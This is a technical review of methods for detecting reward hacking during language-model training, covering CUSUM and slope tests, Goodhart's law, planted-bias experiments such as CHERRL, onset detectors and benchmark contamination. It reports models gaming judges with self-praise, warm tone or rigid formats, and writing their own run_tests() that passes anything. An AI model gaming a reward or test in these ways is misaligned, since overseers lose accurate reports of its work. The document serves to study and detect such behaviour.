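The thresholds in earlier sections assume a constant baseline, so they do not apply as they stand to training, where the proxy, target and gap can all move from the first step. Suppose the gap in a healthy run widens by 0.2 points per checkpoint, with a standard error of 1.9. A CUSUM test with its baseline fixed at the start would raise an alarm at around checkpoint 14 from the trend alone, so the usual ARL of 931 does not apply.

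One remedy is **detrending**, in which the team fits a trend to the early checkpoints and monitors departures from it, as Glock and colleagues did for worn bearings. But errors in a fitted trend grow the further it is extended. A line fitted to the first 20 checkpoints has a standard error of 2.2 points by checkpoint 40, which is more than the noise in a single reading of the gap. This error also has the same sign from one checkpoint to the next, so CUSUM adds it up. Refitting the line as training continues reduces the error but, like any moving baseline, can hide a slow divergence.

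Another option is a **reference run**, which uses the same prompts and settings and whose outputs people have checked and found sound. The team subtracts the reference run's gap from the new run's gap at the same *d*. This raises the standard error from 1.9 to 2.7 points, or to 2.1 with the average of four reference runs. Several reference runs are useful anyway, because two runs with identical settings can develop differently by chance.

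The reference has to match the reward model as well as the settings. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied training in rounds, where developers collect new preferences on the latest outputs, retrain the reward model and optimise against it again. When they kept all the earlier preference data and restarted the language model each time, the gap narrowed from round to round. A reference run from the first round would therefore allow too large a gap by the fourth.

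They trained for 6,000 steps and evaluated every 300, so a run may provide only about 20 readings. Over 20 readings, a CUSUM threshold of four standard errors keeps the chance of a false alarm to about 6%. But detecting a shift of one standard error then takes more than eight readings, or about 2,500 steps. Scoring more outputs at each checkpoint would help more than adjusting the threshold.

The team can also leave the trend in place and **test for a change of slope**. Before the change the mean gap is *a* + *bt*, and after it the mean is *a* + *bt* + *c*(*t* − κ), where *c* is the extra widening per checkpoint. As with GLR, the test tries every possible κ and keeps the one that fits best. If the team knows the earlier trend, the evidence *m* checkpoints after the change is about

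*c* × √(*m*³/3) / σ

standard errors, because the squared deviations add up as *c*²(1 + 4 + 9 + … + *m*²). With σ = 1.9 and an extra 0.3 points per checkpoint, the evidence reaches four standard errors after 12 checkpoints. Halving the extra slope makes detection take about 1.6 times as long, compared with four times for halving a sudden shift in level.

This test suits a model that suddenly discovers how to exploit the proxy. The curves of Gao and colleagues show no such sudden change. In the worked example, the rate at which the gap widens rises smoothly from 0.4 per 100 steps at step 100 to 1.0 per 100 steps at the peak. A slope test would eventually raise an alarm, but its estimated date of change would mean little.

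All of these statistics use averages, which can miss changes in the few outputs with the highest rewards. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards, using the same distance (MMD) that Ganitidis and colleagues applied to coughs. In every round, this distance rose again at high KL divergence, showing mismatches that the average scores did not capture.

### Whether a decline has to follow

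According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the proxy further no longer helps the target, from a strong form, in which it harms the target.

If the proxy equals the target plus an error, the target value of the options with the highest proxy scores depends on how common extreme errors are.

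| Target | Error | Average target as selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Limited range | Exponential | Rises, then stays level (weak form) |
| Limited range | Power law | Rises, then falls back to where it began (strong form) |

When a proxy's errors follow a power law, very large errors are relatively common. An extreme proxy score almost always comes from an extreme error, which has nothing to do with quality, so choosing the highest scores becomes much like choosing at random. In one example, the gain in the target disappears entirely even though proxy and target have a correlation above 0.99 over all options. A high correlation on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise hard.

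When the target and the error are both normally distributed, a drop in correlation can be a false alarm. Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between proxy and target is 0.89 over all outputs, 0.53 among the top 1% by proxy score and 0.46 among the top 0.1%. The average target score in those two top groups is 2.4 and 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, so stricter selection keeps improving quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this the benign form of Goodhart's law in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Training that concentrates outputs at high proxy scores could lower the correlation in the same way, and a monitor based on that correlation would then flag a run that is going well.

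Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that errors are unrelated to quality. In one of their examples, poor outputs tend to have larger errors, and the target falls to its minimum. It falls faster when extreme errors are *less* common, so knowing how common they are is not enough to predict how the target will behave.

A widening gap can occur with any of these outcomes, so it doesn't show that a decline will follow. The models also describe choosing among fixed options, which is close to best-of-*n* sampling, but training produces new kinds of output. Gao and colleagues think the decline they measured came mostly from outputs unlike those the reward model had learned from. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, but a model can keep lengthening its answers long after this stops helping.

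A team that has both proxy and target scores for individual outputs can at least look at the largest errors. A few poor outputs with very high proxy scores may barely affect the average gap, but they are a reason to expect worse divergence as optimisation continues.

### A stopping rule that does not need the target

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for stopping training before the target can fall. It describes a policy, an agent's way of choosing actions, by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the proxy and the target each correspond to a direction in the space of policies, with some angle between them. Training first moves the policy straight along the proxy's direction until it reaches a limit, for instance when the agent never takes some action and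 so can't take it any less. The policy then has to move along the limit, where it gains proxy reward more slowly and may lose target reward.

Suppose the team knows that the angle between proxy and target is at most θ, and the next training step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the step makes an angle of φ + θ with the target's direction. The target can't fall as long as φ + θ is at most 90°, which is the same as cos φ ≥ sin θ. And cos φ is simply the proxy reward gained per unit of movement, as a share of the maximum possible. The team should therefore stop before the first step for which

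proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × (maximum gain per unit of distance)

If θ is 30°, for example, training stops when the proxy's rate of gain falls below half its maximum.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states. Without the rule, the target rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. With it, the target never fell, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss is high because the rule stops early enough to prevent a fall for any target within the angle θ, including many that would have kept improving.

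The guarantee fails if the true angle is larger than θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a limited number of hard-to-obtain target measurements, so the rule reduces the need for target data but doesn't remove it. Computing the action frequencies also looks impractical for a language model, which can face an enormous number of situations. One rough substitute, the proxy's gain per unit of *d*, would have been useless in the worked example because the proxy keeps gaining at the same rate throughout the target's decline.

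### When target scores are scarce or come from a better proxy

Often the team can score the proxy at every checkpoint but can collect only a few target scores. Suppose people can rate 2,000 outputs over 100 checkpoints. Rating 20 outputs at every checkpoint provides about as much information on a slow decline as rating 200 at every tenth. Rating at every checkpoint is usually better because it detects a sudden collapse sooner. The prediction-powered estimates described earlier can use a judge to make the estimate at each checkpoint more precise than the few ratings alone would allow.

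If some checkpoints have no ratings, the team shouldn't fill in the missing ratings by predicting the target from the proxy. That would assume the old relation between the two still holds, which is what the test is meant to check. The team can choose when to collect ratings, though. It could rate more outputs once the proxy moves beyond the range seen in earlier runs. An anytime-valid test allows this, as long as the team decides whether to include the new ratings before looking at them.

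In other cases the "target" is itself a proxy, such as a larger reward model or a stronger judge. The gap then leaves out any error that the two scores share. Suppose a model learns to write longer answers, and their true quality falls by 4 points. The extra length adds 10 points to the proxy and 7 to the judge's score, so after the drop in quality they rise by 6 and 3. The measured gap widens by 3 points instead of 10, and a test for a decline in the target misses the drop in quality because the judge's score went up.

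Shared errors also raise the correlation between the two scores, so pairing can look most effective when the judge is least independent of the proxy. Gao and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their gold model cannot be used to detect differences between the labels and what people actually want, and that correlation between reward models may make their results differ from those with real raters.

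A small human sample can detect a 7-point bias. If the difference between human and judge scores for the same output has a standard deviation of about 25 points, the average difference over 200 outputs has a standard error of 1.8 points. Comparing that average at the start and end of training, with 200 outputs each time, raises the standard error to 2.5 points, and the bias is nearly three times that. The team should also keep the stronger judge out of training, because even choosing the final checkpoint by its score optimises against it slightly.

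### Scoring a proxy's record

Before relying on a proxy, the team can check how well it predicted the target in the past. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes a score based on earlier A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to an old or a new version of a product. Each test provides the new version's effect on the proxy and on a long-term outcome, and the score is

*R* = 0.6*C* + 0.2*D* + 0.2(1 − *F*)

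*C* is the correlation across A/B tests between the effect on the proxy and the long-term effect, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *D* is the share of tests in which both effects have the same sign. *F* is the share of user segments in which the effect on the proxy has the opposite sign to the overall long-term effect. A model developer could use past model updates in place of A/B tests and prompt types in place of user segments.

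Amudala simulated 80 tests from two public datasets. On advertising data, the best proxy scored 0.80 and pointed the wrong way in 13% of segments. On video recommendations, it scored 0.62 and pointed the wrong way in 68%. Decisions based on the proxy matched those based on the long-term outcome 98.4% of the time on average. But the long-term effect was positive in all 50 advertising tests and in 29 of the 30 video tests, so a rule that approved every new version would have done equally well. Ranking the proxies by correlation alone picked the same best proxy.

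Checking the gap by segment still seems worth adopting, since the average gap can stay level while the gap widens on coding prompts and narrows on others. But a proxy's good record of tracking its target comes from past updates, which may not have optimized against the proxy hard enough to expose its weaknesses.

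## Experiments on finding the onset of reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting flaws in how it is computed, without doing the task better. To measure how quickly a method detects it, researchers need training runs with a known onset, the step at which the hacking began. The onset is unknown in ordinary runs because nobody measures the true quality of every output, and because a judge usually has several biases that a model may exploit at once.

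### A planted bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get round this by planting a bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One grades each output against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The other looks only for a particular feature, such as an answer that praises itself, and adds a bonus if it finds it:

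proxy score = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the output has the feature, otherwise 0)

Clean scores run from 0 to 1, so the bonus is worth half the range. Wang and colleagues tested four such features: certain words, a warm tone, self-praise and a rigid format. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with each feature on two sets of tasks, instruction following (VerInstruct) and medical questions (HealthBench). The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

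The damage from reward hacking depended on the bonus. Training on HealthBench without a bonus raised the model's benchmark score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. With the tone bonus the score ended at 43.2, so hacking eliminated most of the gain but left the model no worse than before training.

Wang and colleagues date the onset of reward hacking using two signals: the gap between the average proxy and clean scores, and the share of outputs containing the shortcut among those with a proxy score of at least 0.99. They detect the shortcut by matching text patterns. They smooth both signals over five steps and date the onset to the first step at which both reach their thresholds. They do this for all 12 pairings of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four share thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). The most common date is the reference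 onset, and the earliest and latest dates give a range.

| Run | Reference onset (step) | Range over the 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

The choice of thresholds moves the estimated onset by 14 steps or fewer in four runs, but by 142 steps in the VerInstruct format run. The difference is due to how quickly the shortcut spread. In the HealthBench run with favoured words, the shortcut's share rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111. In the format run, it rose only from 20% at step 171 to 30% at step 311, probably because the format is hard for such a small model to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the format 66% of the time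 and the others at least 95% of the time.

The model tended to find a shortcut sooner if good answers already contained it. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise in successful answers were about half those in unsuccessful ones, and the two self-praise runs had the latest onsets. A team could use this pattern to decide which shortcuts to watch for first, though six runs are weak evidence.

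CHERRL's gap is much less noisy than one a team would normally measure, because both scores contain the same clean score. Subtracting one score from the other removes the clean score and leaves half the share of outputs with the feature. A gap of 0.10 therefore means that the second judge found the feature in 20% of outputs.

Wang and colleagues call their onset dates an operational reference, not ground truth. Five of them labelled 120 outputs without knowing which step each came from, and agreed closely on whether the shortcut was absent, emerging or dominant. Their agreement supports the labels for individual outputs but doesn't establish which step should count as the onset.

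### Detectors that read the finished log

Wang and colleagues then tested whether several detectors could find the onset without access to the clean scores, the bonus or the reference dates. Their detector, RHDA, is a language-model agent that is given the prompts, rubrics, outputs and proxy scores at each step. It compares early outputs with late ones, guesses what the shortcut is, measures how common it is at steps in between, and narrows down the date. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on four models. They also tested two simpler monitors that read the model's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, three examples at a time.

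| Detector | Total distance from the reference onsets (steps) | Total distance outside the ranges (steps) | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
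| Reasoning monitor | 217 (three runs) | 172 | 3 |
| Reasoning monitor with scores | 300 (three runs) | 255 | 3 |

The best agent's estimates are off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs. The format run accounts for 82 of those steps, though the estimate there still falls inside the range. On the other five runs, the average error is less than eight steps. The reasoning monitors missed half the runs, and their estimates also varied between trials. In repeated trials on four runs, the standard deviation of the basic monitor's estimate was about 160 steps, compared with about 8 for RHDA.

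The second RHDA version dated the onset of self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but wrongly attributed it to a format template. A team acting on that diagnosis would have fixed the wrong part of its judge.

All of these detectors worked on finished runs, so they could use later outputs to recognise the shortcut and then search backwards for its first appearance. Those outputs don't exist yet during live training. One exploratory version compared little more than the first and last checkpoints. Without a fuller search, it recognised the hacking but dated it to the last checkpoint, step 631, when the reference onset was step 116.

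A team could still run RHDA during training, for instance every 50 steps on the log so far. Each analysis cost about five cents. But every new analysis could raise a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate is unknown because Wang and colleagues report no detector results for runs without hacking, although they had two such runs and others trained with no bonus at all.

The comparison also includes no CUSUM test. CUSUM would easily detect these shortcuts once someone knew what to count. Suppose a team checks 200 outputs per step for the phrase "feel free", one of the closings rewarded on HealthBench, and its share jumps from 2% to 20%. The standard error before the jump is 1 point, so the next reading is far outside the normal range. The hard part is choosing the phrase, which the agent does well. The two methods could be combined, with the agent proposing shortcuts and a CUSUM tracking each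 one, as long as the thresholds account for the number of series.

### Stopping after several falls in a row

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a much simpler detector in *EvalStop*, using only a held-out evaluation score. It stops a run once that score has fallen *k* times in a row and keeps the best checkpoint. The method is meant for cloud platforms where many customers' training jobs share the same chips, so stopping a bad run frees capacity for others. They considered CUSUM but preferred a rule that operators can easily understand.

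The evidence comes entirely from simulation. In 60% of the simulated runs that use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the evaluation score peaks between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declines. In the other 40%, it keeps rising. The platform checks each run at intervals of 15% of its length. With *k* = 2, the rule stopped 99% of the hacking runs (recall), and 98% of the runs it stopped were hacking (precision). The reported false-positive rate was 1.5%.

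The 1.5% false-positive rate is slightly too low for healthy RLHF runs, because the calculation evidently includes the platform's other training jobs, which rarely decline. A rival rule that stops every RLHF run at a fixed point has a reported false-positive rate of 64.5%, but that rate would be 100% if it covered only healthy RLHF runs. Among those runs alone, the 1.5% becomes about 2.3%.

Even 2.3% is low, and it depends on healthy runs continuing to improve. Suppose instead that a run has levelled off and only independent noise moves its score. Four scores can come in 24 different orders, all equally likely, and only one of them falls at every step. Three straight falls therefore occur in 1 of 24 sets of four scores, and two straight falls in 1 of 6 sets of three. Repeated checking adds to these chances:

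| Number of checks on a flat score | Chance of two falls in a row | Chance of three falls in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 4% |
| 6 | 52% | 11% |
| 20 | 97% | 47% |

With the threshold of four standard errors used earlier for short runs, CUSUM has only about a 6% chance of a false alarm over 20 readings. It also accounts for how far the score falls, whereas Zhang and colleagues' rule treats a fall of 0.001 the same as a fall of 0.1.

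The simulator also uses independent, normally distributed noise, so the difference comes from the rising curve. If a score climbs by 1.4 standard deviations of the noise between checks, it falls twice in a row in only about 0.4% of sets of three consecutive checks. Six checks contain four such sets, so this would happen in about 1.5% of runs, close to the simulated result. But the 29% in the table would apply to a real run that levels off for its last four checks.

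Correlated noise would probably raise the false-positive rate, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If the score wandered like a random walk, three straight falls would occur in 1 of 8 sets instead of 1 of 24. Even with independent noise, when they increased the noise from 0.01 to 0.12, the reported false-positive rate rose from zero to 14%, or about 22% of healthy RLHF runs, and recall fell from 100% to 70%.

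Zhang and colleagues recommend more frequent evaluation, because checking after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computing time, compared with 10% at the usual interval. But in the example above, the score would climb only a third as much between these more frequent checks. Two straight falls would occur in about 6.5% of sets of three consecutive checks, and with 18 such sets per run, well over half the healthy runs would be stopped. Zhang and colleagues don't report the false-positive rate at this interval, so some of the saving may have come from stopping healthy runs.

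A larger *k* would reduce these errors, but only if enough checks remain after the peak, and at the usual interval there are two or three. Raising *k* from 2 to 3 cut the number of stopped runs from 93 to 57, and at *k* = 4 the rule stopped only two runs.

### A decline measured by two judges

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to 1,000 other medical questions. The stronger judge's score, used as the target, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. GPT-4o mini's score, the proxy, kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two widened from 29 points to as much as 44.

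A second model, trained on science rubrics, declined much further. Its target score peaked near step 200 and then fell 21.5 points, to about 46% at step 600. Almost any test would detect that. The medical model's decline of about 3 points is harder to detect, particularly because its peak is the highest of about 30 noisy readings and probably overstates the model's best quality. The gap between the medical model's proxy and target scores widened several times as much as its target score fell, so a chart of the gap would be easier to read. But, as in the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted, a wider gap would not indicate when quality had peaked.

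Yang and colleagues don't interpret the size of the gap, since one judge may be more generous than the other. They look for the two scores moving in opposite directions, which a constant bias in either judge can't cause. Judging errors that change with the model's style could cause it, so they also examined the outputs. Late in the science run, every answer reached the length limit, and the answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists. A chart of answer length would have revealed this change without the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much, but it could not have shown that quality had fallen.

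Such declines were already known. Yang and colleagues cite *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, published by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in 2022, among the classic results indicating that hard optimisation against a fixed, imperfect proxy ends in reward hacking. To counter this, they leave out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. Leaving out 50% raised the average target score over steps 400 to 600 by 2.0 points on medicine and 7.0 on science. Even so, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, so a team using the method would still need a monitor.

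Only one setting was run twice, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the medical data with 50% dropout. Its two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1% over the later steps, and this 3.1-point difference is as large as the whole decline seen with the medical data. Because runs with the same settings varied this much, a single reference run would be a poor baseline.

### Comparing each prompt with itself

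Averages can also conceal opposite changes on different prompts. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, therefore compares the model's answers to the same prompt at two successive checkpoints and classifies each pair by the direction in which the scores moved:

| | Judge's score rises | Judge's score falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy rises** | Stable alignment | Reward hacking |
| **Proxy falls** | Proxy under-alignment | Optimisation collapse |

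A pair counts as stagnation if neither score moves, and as ambiguous if only one does. A second judge provides a separate warning if its score moves in the opposite direction to the first judge's. Distinguishing hacking from collapse is useful because they need different remedies. Hacking points to a flaw in the reward model, while collapse means training is lowering even the score it is supposed to raise.

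Abahana applied this to models about the size of GPT-2, which are very small by current standards. In the most aggressive training setting, 37 of 256 pairs (14%) counted as reward hacking. In 3 of 12 settings, reward hacking appeared on individual prompts but not in the checkpoint averages.

These results may be mostly noise. The main analysis counts practically any movement in a score as a rise or fall. In the aggressive setting, the four cells of the table held 26, 37, 30 and 27 pairs, reading across the rows. If both scores had moved at random, each cell would have held about 30, and differences this large would be common. The calmer settings had fewer hacking pairs, but many of their scores did not move at all. A larger tolerance, or several answers per prompt at each checkpoint, would give a better test.

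Abahana also trained a model to predict which prompts would show hacking at the next checkpoint. It ranked a hacking pair above a non-hacking one 82% of the time. At its chosen threshold it found 79% of the hacking pairs, but five out of six warnings were false. The training and test data shared prompts and runs, so the result may not carry over to a new run. Chance could also account for some of the success, because an unusually high judge score tends to fall at the next checkpoint and an unusually low proxy score tends to rise, and the two together look like reward hacking.

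### Disturbing the output instead of measuring the target

All the methods so far either need a target score or search the outputs for suspicious patterns. The Evaluator Stress Test, which Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, propose, checks what the proxy score depends on. It changes an output's format, for example by removing headers, while keeping its meaning. It separately changes the content, for example by paraphrasing, while keeping the format. The judge scores five variants of each kind, and the test compares the average drops:

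*G* = drop from changing format / (drop from changing format + drop from changing content)

A high *G* suggests that an output's score came from its presentation. In one of Akter and colleagues' examples, a good summary's score fell by 0.08 when they changed its format and by 0.15 when they changed its content, so *G* is 0.35. In their example of gaming, the score fell by 0.31 with a new format but rose by 0.12 with new content, which makes *G* 1.63. They describe *G* as lying between 0 and 1, so the formula as given doesn't handle score increases properly.

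The paper compares the test's results with human labels on 1,200 language-model outputs. On summaries scored by GPT-4, the test reached 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall. The paper also reports these as the overall figures, but they are the best among eight combinations of task and judge. The lowest precision was 70.1% and the lowest recall was 73.7%. In experiments on agents in games and simulated robots, which changed exploitable features such as the simulator's physics, precision was 78.4% and recall was 81.7% over 2,156 labelled episodes.

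A test with these error rates is unreliable for judging a single output, but it could still work well as a monitor. Suppose the test flags 79% of gamed outputs and 6% of others, which are about the rates Akter and colleagues report. If the true share of gamed outputs rises from 5% to 20%, the flagged share rises from about 10% to 21%. With 200 outputs per checkpoint, the standard error is 2.1 points, so the rise is about five standard errors and CUSUM would detect it almost at once. This works only if the error rates stay constant while the model changes. When Akter and colleagues had an attacker who knew the test try to evade it, precision fell to 66%.

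In runs of ten checkpoints, the combined detector reportedly raised an alarm a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a loss of quality. The detector includes a check on the correlation between judge and human scores, which fell from 0.84 to 0.61 during training in one experiment. This check needs human scores at each checkpoint, so the warning doesn't come from the stress test alone. It raises an alarm when the drop in correlation exceeds the usual drop by two standard deviations. With ten independent, normally distributed checks per run, that threshold would give a false alarm in about 20% of healthy runs.

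### Forecasting the onset before training

A team that knew roughly when to expect hacking could save its expensive ratings for that period. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to forecast the onset before a run begins. They train models on programming problems with a deliberate loophole in the scoring. In the main version, the prompt names a function, run_tests(), that will check the solution but doesn't include it, so the model can write its own version that passes anything. Deng and colleagues have the real tests, so they can label every output as correct, hacked or neither. They define the onset as the first step at which at least half the outputs are hacked.

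Their simulator stores the probability of each of the three outcomes for every problem. At each step it draws outcomes for the scheduled problems, then adjusts the probabilities according to the rewards for those outcomes. A successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. Deng and colleagues fitted these effects to 10 training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used them to predict how a 4-billion-parameter model would behave in eight training set-ups. The simulator needs a sample of the larger model's outputs from before training, but it doesn't need a training run of that model.

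The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs to predict the median of five others from the same set-up gave a larger error of 23.5%, mainly because runs of the same set-up differ so much. One set-up had no error under either method, presumably because its runs never reached the onset and so were counted as reaching it at the final step. Without that set-up, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

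In the real runs, a model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset sooner. Sampling more outputs per problem made the onset come earlier, and starting with easy problems tended to do the same. When Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four new problem orders, the real onset came 97% later on average than with four ordinary orders.

Live detection should be fairly easy in this setting, because every output is labelled as a hack or not. At the usual 256 outputs per step, a rise from 1% to 5% in the share of hacked outputs is about six standard errors if the outputs are independent. Outputs for the same problem resemble one another, so the evidence is weaker, but CUSUM should still raise an alarm long before the share reaches 50%. Using SimHack's approach on open-ended tasks, which have no such labels, would first require a reliable way to recognise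 a hack.

### Testing a live detector

None of these experiments runs a CUSUM or an e-process during real training and reports both its delay and its false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of runs without hacking trigger an alarm, a detector would have to raise no alarms in 59 such runs. If it raised no alarms in CHERRL's two runs without hacking, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78% at the same confidence level.

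Based on the GPU time Deng and colleagues report, 59 runs would take about 2,900 GPU-hours for the 4-billion-parameter model and under 800 for the smaller one. They have already collected 325 runs and plan to release them, but these cover only small models and programming problems. Any that stayed free of hacking could serve as healthy runs, and the rest could be used to measure how long a detector takes to respond.

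The delay also depends on the definition of onset. In the HealthBench run with favoured words, Wang and colleagues' rule puts the onset at step 91, but the shortcut's share among high-scoring outputs did not reach half until about step 107. An alarm at step 100 would be nine steps late by their rule and about seven steps early by a halfway rule like that of Deng and colleagues.

The steps before onset in each hacking run are an easier source of healthy data to get. CHERRL's six runs contain about 1,500 such steps, and any alarm during them would count as false. This works for shortcuts that spread suddenly, but it can penalize early detection of gradual ones. In the VerInstruct format run, an alarm at step 200 would count as false, even though a fifth of the high-scoring outputs already used the shortcut by step 171.

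## When benchmark scores part from capability

A public benchmark score is a proxy for a capability, such as fixing bugs in real software, and the two can diverge even without reward hacking during training. The score is too high if the model has trained on the test items or exploits the scorer, and too low if faulty items reject correct answers.

Training on the test items can raise a score substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of each of six benchmarks. The contaminated model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. A version trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples reached 61.2%, so the leaked items produced more than half of that 18.7-point gain with about 1% of the data. The contaminated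 model still failed nearly half of the items it had trained on, so a middling score does not rule out contamination.

### Before and after the training cutoff

A model cannot have trained on problems published after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If earlier problems leaked into that data, its score should drop on problems published after the cutoff. The series here orders one model's scores by the problems' publication dates.

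For *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024. GPT-4o did worse on problems from the LeetCode site published since November 2023, its official training-data cutoff. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September, when DeepSeek released its models.

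When the date of a possible change is known, one comparison of scores before and after it is enough, and a difference of 1.96 standard errors is significant at the 5% level. Without a date, 13 months of problems can be split in 12 places, and a Bonferroni correction for testing them all raises the threshold to 2.87 standard errors. For an 80% chance of detection, the true drop must be about 2.8 standard errors with a known date and 3.7 with a search, so the search needs about 75% more problems to detect the same drop. A known date also narrows down the cause, since a drop in an arbitrary month could have many explanations.

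This advantage disappears if the analyst picks the date after seeing the monthly scores. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, solved 36.5% of problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones. Based on the number of problems, the drop is roughly 1.9 standard errors, which is borderline if the date was fixed in advance and unconvincing if the analyst searched for it.

Harder problems can produce the same drop. Suppose a model solves 80% of easy problems, 35% of medium ones and 5% of hard ones. If the mix changes from 40% easy, 40% medium and 20% hard to 25%, 45% and 30%, its score falls from 47% to 37% without any contamination. The labelled mix in *LiveCodeBench* hardly changed, with hard problems making up 22% of the total before September 2023 and 25% afterwards. This change in the mix would lower the model's score by less than a point, but the labels may not capture every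 change in difficulty.

Jain and colleagues have two better controls. Scores on problems from AtCoder, another contest site, stayed fairly level over the same months, except perhaps in May and June. Several other models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3, showed no drastic change either, so the LeetCode problems had probably not become much harder for models in general.

The second control is also more precise. With 100 problems on each side of the cutoff and pass rates near 40%, the drop has a standard error of 6.9 points. Subtracting the drop on an equal number of AtCoder problems raises the standard error to 9.8 points. Subtracting a clean model's drop on the same LeetCode problems instead lowers it to 5.4 points, if the two models' results have a correlation of 0.7. Pairing reduces the error here as it does with proxy and target scores.

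The clean model should be about as capable as the suspect one, but such models are scarce. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that for most benchmarks, every available model has a training cutoff after the benchmark's release. The clean models that do exist tend to be older and weaker, so comparing models by cutoff mixes the effect of contamination with differences in ability. The paper found a stable effect, about seven standard errors, only with a benchmark released midway through the range of the models' cutoffs, where clean and exposed models overlapped in ability.

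### When rewriting removes the drop

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, dispute how much we can infer from a drop in scores at the cutoff. They used a language model to write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months, and tested eight models on them. Scores averaged 2.2 points higher on questions from after the cutoff. But when they blanked out words in the abstracts of papers used by an earlier benchmark, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower after the cutoff. The drop on *LiveCodeBench* disappeared when a language model rewrote the problems.

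These results do not seem to refute Jain and colleagues. Rewriting a problem makes it harder to recognise, so if the drop then disappears, memory of the original wording may well have caused the drop. The results are stronger evidence against inferring that a benchmark with no drop must be uncontaminated. The 2.2-point rise also suggests that the later questions were slightly easier, which could hide a small contamination effect.

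Some of the evidence is weak. On a second set of 400 papers, the fill-in-the-blank drops were only 0.7 to 2.3 points, about one standard error or less. The confidence interval for the 2.2-point rise treats 16 averages as independent, although the eight models answered the same questions.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports more direct evidence. Base models, which have had no fine-tuning, reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input. The paper also reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on familiar tasks and 62.5% on slightly altered ones. The altered tasks might be harder, which could explain the lower score but not the word-for-word recall.

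### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software tasks that engineers had already checked for fairness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of them, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Most of the flawed tests required implementation details or extra features that the task description did not mention.

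If nobody could solve those 82 tasks from the description alone, the highest possible score without inside knowledge would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, leaving it only 2.7 percentage points below that limit.

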